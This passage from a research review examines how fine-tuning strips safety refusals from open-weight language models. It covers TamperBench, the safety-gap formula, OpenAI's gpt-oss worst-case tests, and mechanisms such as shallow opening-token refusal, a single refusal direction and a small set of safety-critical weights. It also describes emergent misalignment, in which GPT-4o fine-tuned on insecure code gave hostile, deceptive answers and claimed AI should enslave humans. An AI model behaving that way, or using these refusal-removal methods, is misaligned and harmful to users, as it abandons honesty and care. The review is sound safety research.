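Laboratory experiments don't show what has happened to the derivative models that people actually download. Han and Takahashi (2026) examined some of these models in *Safety Direction Adapter* before testing a method of repair. They started with about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, whose pages listed them as derivatives of four small base models. They narrowed these down by keyword and by how well each model's page documented it, then picked a varied set by hand. The main comparison covers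 12 models, eight related to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. They tested each one on 15 public benchmarks and compared it with the official instruction-trained version.

On a 100-point scale where higher means safer, the eight Llama models scored 4.9 points lower than the official version on average, ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The four Qwen models averaged 0.7 points higher on safety but 20.1 points lower on accepting harmless requests. The Qwen model with the largest safety gain, 18.5 points, did 29.7 points worse on harmless requests, so it probably scored as safer because it refused more requests of every kind. The most consistent loss was in knowledge and reasoning, where scores fell by more than nine points in both families.

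These averages are not a reliable guide to the typical public model. Han and Takahashi say that their sample is not random and leans towards well-documented models. They deliberately included models whose makers had set out to remove refusals or had trained on harmful data. They also counted Meta's raw pretrained model among the eight, although it never had instruction training. That model had the largest safety loss, and without it the average loss shrinks from 4.9 points to 3.1. Surprisingly, the Llama model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, less than a model adapted for writing code. Either the official one-billion-weight model refused too little to begin with, or the score doesn't capture much of what changed.

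### Emergent misalignment

All of these studies measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain makes a model behave badly towards users who have not asked for anything harmful.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, including assertions that AI should enslave humans. It did this in about 20% of its answers to a chosen set of open-ended questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples explained that they wanted insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The assistant's apparent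 intentions in the examples seem to have mattered too.

Fraser and colleagues place Betley and colleagues' experiment between harmful and harmless fine-tuning. Each example looks like ordinary programming help, but the answer would hurt the person who used it. The result also differs from a loss of refusal, because the model was more likely to refuse harmful requests than a model fine-tuned to comply with them, even though it was more hostile in ordinary conversation.

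The hostility is broad but uneven, and the original model may partly determine where it shows up. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well it would answer afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better overall.

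A test made up only of harmful requests can miss emergent misalignment, because the model may still refuse them. To find it, a tester also has to ask ordinary questions and read the answers.

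## Measuring what a modified model will and can do

Counting refusals shows whether a fine-tuned model will try to help with something harmful, but not whether its help would be useful. These are separate questions because fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help and less able to at the same time.

### Compliant but damaged models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TamperBench* when they searched for the training settings that would make open-weight models most harmful. When they put no other condition on the search, some of the modified models scored as very harmful but had lost much of their general ability. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B originally got 59% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 18% after the retraining that made it look most harmful. Such a model might answer every request for help making a poison, but its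 instructions would be much less likely to work.

Refusals can also make a model look safer than it is, because safety training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Testers therefore need to measure ability as well. They can ignore modifications that damage the model too much, or combine willingness and knowledge in a single score.

### TamperBench and its limit on lost ability

To limit the loss of capability, Hossain and colleagues count a modification only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 45% must still score at least 40.5%. Of the modifications that pass, they look for the one that produces the most harmful answers. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

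The loss of safety depends on the training settings, so the researchers had a search program try 40 configurations for each pair of model and kind of tampering, and reported the worst result within the limit. This is a sensible standard for open-weight models, since anyone who holds the weights can retrain them repeatedly and keep the version that works best.

The researchers tested nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one by changing all the weights and the other by using LoRA. Two more did the same with harmful data, and a fifth used harmful data in several languages. Three combined harmful data with jailbreaks. The ninth left the weights alone and altered the model's activations while it ran.

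The main experiment covered 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Every model, including those five, had a worst-case score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

The six kinds of harmful training had similar effects, with average harmfulness scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Altering a model's internal numbers while it ran had a milder effect on the larger models in the group. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than hostile tampering but still raised the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the hostile kinds. Both averages use the most harmful outcome the search found in each case.

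The researchers also compared raw pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-trained versions were usually slightly more harmful after tampering. They refused about as often as the raw models but gave better answers to harmful requests, a difference that counting refusals would have missed. The pattern was reversed in the Qwen3 family, because the instruction-trained models refused more often and gave worse answers when they complied. After hostile tampering, the instruction-trained model with 4 billion weights had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the raw one.

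The two larger models tested were no more resistant than smaller ones. In searches of 30 configurations using LoRA and 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 under the most damaging jailbreak method, almost the same as the smaller model's 0.89. Hossain and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

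The 10% limit is only a rough guide to whether a model still works. To save computing, the team used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. With a sample of that size, chance can easily move a score of 45% by two percentage points, almost half the drop the limit allows. When the team relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, most of all in two of the smaller Qwen models. MMLU-Pro is a fair but imperfect stand-in for other abilities. When a model's score on it fell by 10% or more, its scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

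TamperBench's main results also don't measure dangerous knowledge. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, but such answers can be wrong. A model could keep its general ability and answer harmful questions confidently while getting the important details wrong. The experiments covered only safeguards that work by refusal, not models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data.

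### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, test for dangerous knowledge separately and multiply the result by the model's willingness to help. They call the product a model's effective dangerous capabilities:

$$E = A \times C$$

*A* is accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right on a test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. *C* is the compliance rate, the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap *G* is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

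$$G = A_{\text{after}} \times C_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}} \times C_{\text{before}}$$

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

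To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a small model scores 50% on the knowledge test and a large one scores 80%. Suppose also that each complies with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 90% after someone has removed its refusals.

| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, as released | 50% | 5% | 0.025 |
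| Small, refusals removed | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Large, as released | 80% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Large, refusals removed | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Large, damaged by retraining | 30% | 100% | 0.30 |

The safety gap is 0.425 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one, although they look almost equally safe as released. The damaged model complies with every request but scores only 0.30, less than half the score of the large model that kept its knowledge. Even 0.30 overstates what it knows, because a model that always complied but knew nothing would score 0.25 by guessing among the four answers.

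Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and fine-tuning barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, except the 70-billion-weight model, which complied much more often. With their safeguards removed, the models complied with up to 95% of those requests.

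Effective dangerous capabilities therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size. After the researchers removed the safeguards, the figure grew with size, because the larger models contained more knowledge. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Someone who tested only the released versions could conclude that larger models were no more dangerous than small ones.

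The raw accuracy figures probably understate how much more the large models knew than the small ones. If a model guesses among the four choices when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 55% corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers, and 85% to about 80%. By this estimate, the largest model knew about twice as much of the tested material as the smallest.

However, fine-tuning did some damage that the multiple-choice test did not detect. The researchers asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model judge the answers. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. When the team instead suppressed refusal by editing the weights, without any training, answer quality stayed about the same. The formula doesn't account for the quality of written answers, so it may overstate how useful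 the small fine-tuned models would be.

The product is also only a stand-in for how often a model gives correct, usable instructions in response to a dangerous request, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. They know of no public set of realistic requests with expert answers, and they think publishing one could be dangerous. A model that picks the right answer to a harmless biology question may still fail to guide someone through a real procedure, in which case the product is too high. The product could also be too low. In a shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the same team acknowledges that its small datasets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

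### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives an attacker access only to abilities the model already has. A well-funded attacker could also train the model to get better at a dangerous task. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to find out how capable such an attacker could make them at dangerous tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of open-weight models had usually tested only the released version, by counting how often it refused unsafe prompts.

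They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first used the company's own reinforcement-learning software to reward a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it further in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

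In biology, the released model's refusals had hidden a good deal of ability. On a test of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, it scored about zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model was weaker at practical work, and still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training data specifically for that skill.

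The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a more capable OpenAI model whose weights the company had not released. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, so that they could compare ability. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when the DeepSeek model could browse the web.

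Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on harder, unseen challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. No model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on a promising approach.

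According to OpenAI's model card, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was limited, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. An attacker could also put back the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. The team doubts that this would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology text. OpenAI prudently did not release the retrained weights, so outsiders cannot check how close the team came to the maximum.

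The comparison with rival open-weight models has a different weakness, because the team did not retrain those models. Retraining would probably have improved them too, so the study may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

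### Open-weight models released since then

Few developers have reported tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and only the gpt-oss documentation mentioned any test under tampering. The developers of the other nine may have run such tests, but outsiders have no results to examine. There is also no standard procedure for these tests. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although merging two models or compressing one can also weaken safeguards. They also disagree about whether to measure the attacker's effort in training steps, computing power or something else.

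*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators reportedly removed most of the model's refusals in about ten hours for less than 500 dollars. If that is right, a model much larger than those in the 2023 experiments was still cheap to modify.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that size still gives some protection. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, so they expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A low price for removing refusals would weaken this argument but not defeat it, because the attacker would still have to pay to run the model, and training it for new dangerous skills, as OpenAI did, costs far more than stopping it from refusing. Tse,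 Galeev and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, nevertheless want more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for models whose developers can still monitor use. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was one of the nine model families whose documentation mentioned no tampering tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, around the time of its release in July 2026, and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to the news site Forkast, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software flaws, and it helped develop attacks without objecting. Forkast describes the test setting as simulated and non-adversarial, so the result seems to concern the model as released.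 If a model already rarely refuses, a test that only removes refusals will find little difference between the original and modified versions, however dangerous the model is. The model's ability matters more, including any ability that further training could add.

Moonshot tried to reduce that ability in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot claims that the model rivals the top American ones at coding (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

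A model that programs well can learn to find security flaws, so the main uncertainty is how much hacking ability further training would restore. OpenAI's cybersecurity run on gpt-oss suggests such training may achieve little, but gpt-oss was weaker than K3.1 Pro, and OpenAI had not deliberately held back cybersecurity material. A retraining test on K3.1 Pro would give better evidence, but no developer or outside group appears to have published one, or an equivalent of OpenAI's study for any other open-weight model released in late 2026.

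## Why so little training is enough

A short fine-tuning run can remove most of a model's refusals and leave its knowledge almost intact. Researchers have looked for the reason in the opening words of a model's replies, in small regions of its weights, in the volume of its pretraining data and in the geometry of training. Each explanation leads to testable predictions, some of which have failed.

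### Refusal starts in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies. Refusals begin in very few ways. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study of ten-example fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

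Those few words greatly reduce harmful answers, even in a model that has had no safety training. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made every reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help, so even a pretrained model keeps refusing once it has started. Safety training can get most of its effect just by making such openings more likely.

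To find out whether it does so, the researchers took a harmful answer to each request and compared the safety-trained model with its pretrained version at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. At position *k* it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

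where *x* is the request, *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and *v* runs over every token that could come next. The two probabilities belong to the safety-trained model and the pretrained one. If the models agree exactly, the divergence is zero.

In an invented example, the safety-trained model gives a 95% chance to a first word that begins a refusal and 5% to one that begins an answer, and the pretrained model reverses these chances. The divergence between the models at that position is about 2.65. If one model gives a later word a 60% chance and the other gives it 50%, the divergence there is about 0.02.

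In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the pretrained model's much more at the first few tokens than afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models predicted the next token in much the same way. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, although it almost never did so without them.

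Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at refusing beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example refusals do not begin with half of a harmful answer and then change course. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies a model produces, so it never penalizes harmful continuations if the model always opens with a refusal.

Harmful fine-tuning reverses safety training's change to the opening tokens of a response. Unlikely tokens add the most to the loss that fine-tuning minimises, and a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the opening tokens dominate early training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were far larger at the first few positions, and the model's probabilities changed most there. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after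 four and 87.9% after six.

This could also explain why training on one subject weakens refusal on others. Refusals to help with fraud and malware open in much the same way, so training that makes that opening less likely affects both.

### Holding the opening words in place

If the opening tokens matter this much, protecting them during fine-tuning should protect refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual fine-tuning formula with

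$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right) \right]$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> comes from the model being trained, and *p*<sub>safe</sub> comes from a fixed copy of the original safety-trained model. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trainer chooses β<sub>*t*</sub>, which sets how strongly the formula keeps *p*<sub>θ</sub> close to *p*<sub>safe</sub> at position *t*.

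The formula multiplies the ordinary gradient at each token by a weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the ratio of the token's probability in the model being trained to its probability in the original. At the start the ratio is 1, the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as it was. With β at 2, the weight is about 0.02, so training on that token almost stops. With β at 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the rest.

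The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were as follows.

| Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
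| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Two other hostile datasets did more damage, raising the rate to 8.1% and 10.9% with the constrained formula, compared with 79.5% and 90.9% with the ordinary one. On Gemma, the 100 harmful examples produced a rate of 1.9% with the constrained formula and 81.6% with the ordinary one. The constrained formula reduced performance only slightly on most tasks, although Llama lost more than four points in mathematics.

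This experiment is the best evidence for the opening-words account, because refusal survived when the researchers mainly restricted five tokens. Another of their experiments supports the account less well. To extend safety training further into a reply, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. The model then produced harmful content after a five-token harmful opening in only 2.8% of cases, and harmless fine-tuning damaged its safety less. Harmful fine-tuning still removed its refusals, though often less completely. If shallow safety training were the model's only weakness, it should have resisted harmful fine-tuning better.

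### Why safety training barely reaches later words

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason for the pattern. Their starting assumption is that a pretrained model becomes nearly certain how a reply will continue once it has seen enough of it. For any small number ε, there is some position *t*<sub>*c*</sub> after which the model gives every next token in the safety-training answers a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that, beyond that position,

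$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The left side measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a small change in the weights. A language model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token, and *C* limits how strongly the raw scores respond. When ε falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the limit on the probabilities' response falls from 0.2*C* to 0.02*C*. Training on a word that the model already gives a probability near 1 therefore barely changes the weights, so the gradients from later words shrink and safety training mainly changes the opening of a response.

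The full theorem extends this from a single moment to a fixed number of gradient steps. It covers training on example answers and one common way of training on preferences. It requires a small enough learning rate and upper limits on the loss gradient, the response of the raw scores and a measure of curvature. The guarantee weakens slightly with every step.

Real models do not meet the main assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured it on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled far below certainty. They describe probabilities around 0.5 as already high for open-ended language, and treat the data as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. But the theorem gives no useful limit at that level. The step that converts raw scores into probabilities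 always multiplies a change by at most 0.5, so the theorem's limit of √(2ε) adds information only when ε is below one eighth, which means probabilities above 87.5%. The measurements therefore support the direction of the argument but do not prove the size of the effect.

### Refusals that turn into answers

Harmful fine-tuning can evidently change more than a reply's opening words. The opening-words account implies that a reply which begins as a refusal should usually stay one, and the pretrained models in the 2024 study almost always carried a refusal through. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. It began to refuse and then produced harmful content 83 times. For 32 of the requests, the model still put the chance of a refusal opening above 90%, yet it did this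 in 22 of those cases.

Safety may also depend on particular words, wherever they appear in a reply. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its pretrained version and picked out the 50 tokens whose probabilities had risen most, including "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely throughout a reply cut the rate of successful harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had no such effect. During harmful fine-tuning, the model's confidence in the 50 tokens fell along with its safety, but this correlation does not show which caused which. Blocking the tokens altogether raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model must have had other ways to refuse.

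### A small part of the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer uses to represent a token. Suppressing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

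If one pattern controls refusal on every subject, a small change to the weights that weakens the pattern would weaken refusal everywhere. This fits with how fine-tuning on ten examples also affects requests unlike them, but the finding does not show that fine-tuning works by weakening the pattern.

Later work has found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because the request is unsafe, the model lacks an ability, or the request is too vague. Each category had its own direction, but strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much, which suggests that they share a core and vary in style. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews other research, which found that families of directions could control refusal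 and that the direction marking a request as harmful was separate from the one producing the refusal.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied weights instead of activations. In Meta's smaller Llama 2 chat models, about 3% of the weights mattered to safe answers and little to anything else. Disabling them raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from zero to over 90%, while the average score on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Other weights mattered to both safety and general tasks. When the researchers disabled the weights most important to safety without sparing these shared ones, the average score dropped to about 35%.

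Because the region is so small, an obvious defence is to freeze its weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-weight model with harmless examples from Alpaca, freezing the weights most important to safety first. After training on 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 89% with about 67% of all its weights frozen. Freezing helped substantially only with ten training examples, where the failure rate fell from 53% to 23%.

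Protecting the small safety region did not preserve refusal, so fine-tuning cannot be removing refusal just by overwriting that region. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism, and a model with billions of other weights has plenty of room for them.

### Drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the cause lies in the amount of data at each stage of training. Their argument uses the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to store text in less space, using −log₂ *p* bits for a token the model gave probability *p*. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed text.

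A model of limited size that compresses several datasets together does best overall by favouring the largest. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset, standing for pretraining, a much smaller one, standing for safety training, and a still smaller new one, standing for fine-tuning. They prove that as the new dataset grows, the model's compression of the other two worsens at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer spring further:

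$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\theta} \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

|*D*<sub>*i*</sub>| is the size of dataset *i* and plays the part of the spring's stiffness. The second factor is the change in the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the dataset, and plays the part of the stretch. *F* is the same for every dataset. Llama 2's 2 trillion pretraining tokens and roughly 100,000 safety examples give a sense of scale. If each example had 500 tokens, the pretraining data was 40,000 times as large, and the formula implies that fine-tuning would disturb the model's fit to its safety data about 40,000 times as much as its fit to its pretraining data.

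The proof assumes a particular statistical shape for each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. It also simplifies by treating the model as trained on all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning uses only the new one.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained three Llama models on example answers and saved copies at three stages. They then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier copies' outputs might also have been easier to predict, which would produce the same result even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour.

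In the second experiment, which is closer to the question of safety, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and the small model Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. According to Ji and colleagues, safety fell quickly because the models were far from their pretrained behaviour, and levelled off because they had nearly returned to it. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion weights, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had been pretrained on more text.

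*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea from whole datasets to single examples. Examples with large gradients, where the target answer is furthest from what the model would have written, cause most of the model's return to its behavior before safety training. This agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model loses far less safety when it is trained on its own answers.

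### How harmless training could reach refusal

Training on school mathematics often damages safety more than a random change to the weights would, though there is no obvious reason it should. If refusal depends on a small part of the model, harmless training should miss it. For example, if 100 directions in the space of 7 billion weights matter to safety, a random change would put on average only one 70-millionth of its squared length into those directions.

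Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain this by treating fine-tuning as a curved path. At first the training pushes the weights in directions that have almost no effect on safety. But the direction of the push changes as the weights move, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions. Under these conditions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, as it does for an object accelerating from rest. The harm to safety grows with the square of that distance. Together these give

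$$\text{loss of safety} \;\gtrsim\; \lambda \, \gamma^2 \, t^4$$

where λ measures how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions, γ measures how strongly the path bends towards them, and *t* is training time. The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". If the loss followed the formula exactly, doubling the training time would multiply it by 16, so a model could look safe for a while and then fail quickly.

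The law applies only early in training and only when the path bends. It also assumes that the original model's safety training was perfect, although the researchers say weaker assumptions would be enough. It cannot describe the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw when they continued training for several passes.

The experiments tested parts of the theory, but not the fourth-power growth. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity to weight changes is concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how far each change in the weights overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm, with one exception. When they used LoRA, the score did not clearly separate them. They could not measure the bending because the calculation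 takes too much computation for models of this size.

### Harmful requests remain recognisable

A model that has lost its refusals can still hold the information that a request is harmful. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three coding models on 300 harmful examples each, then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored the classifiers by the chance that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the later layers, the score was above 0.97 both before and after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful requests.

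A classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model may not use. Harmful and harmless requests differ in vocabulary, so a classifier might separate them nearly as well using activations from a pretrained model that had never learned to refuse. Tian and colleagues point out that they trained a separate classifier for each version of each model, so the result does not show that the original safety mechanism is still there.

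Guo and colleagues looked for the refusal signal in a safety-trained model after fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples. They converted the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with the safety-trained model's restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This high figure is unsurprising, because almost no computation follows the final layer and nearly any difference between two models would show up there.

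Their recovery experiments are stronger evidence. Ten safety examples brought the harmfulness rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same after training on 5,000. Without any further training, making each reply begin with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. A model could hardly learn which requests are harmful from ten examples, so most of its ability to recognize them must have survived.

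However, the fine-tuning in this study also damaged the model's general abilities considerably. The original Llama model scored 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Its score fell to 55.0% after training on 100 harmless examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. With LoRA, the score was still 68.2% after 100 examples, and the harmfulness rate was 2.4%, compared with a harmfulness rate of 75.4% when all the weights were trained. The sudden collapse may therefore be partly due to harsh training settings, as Kim and colleagues found for other models. LoRA's advantage shrank with more data, and its harmfulness rate was 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

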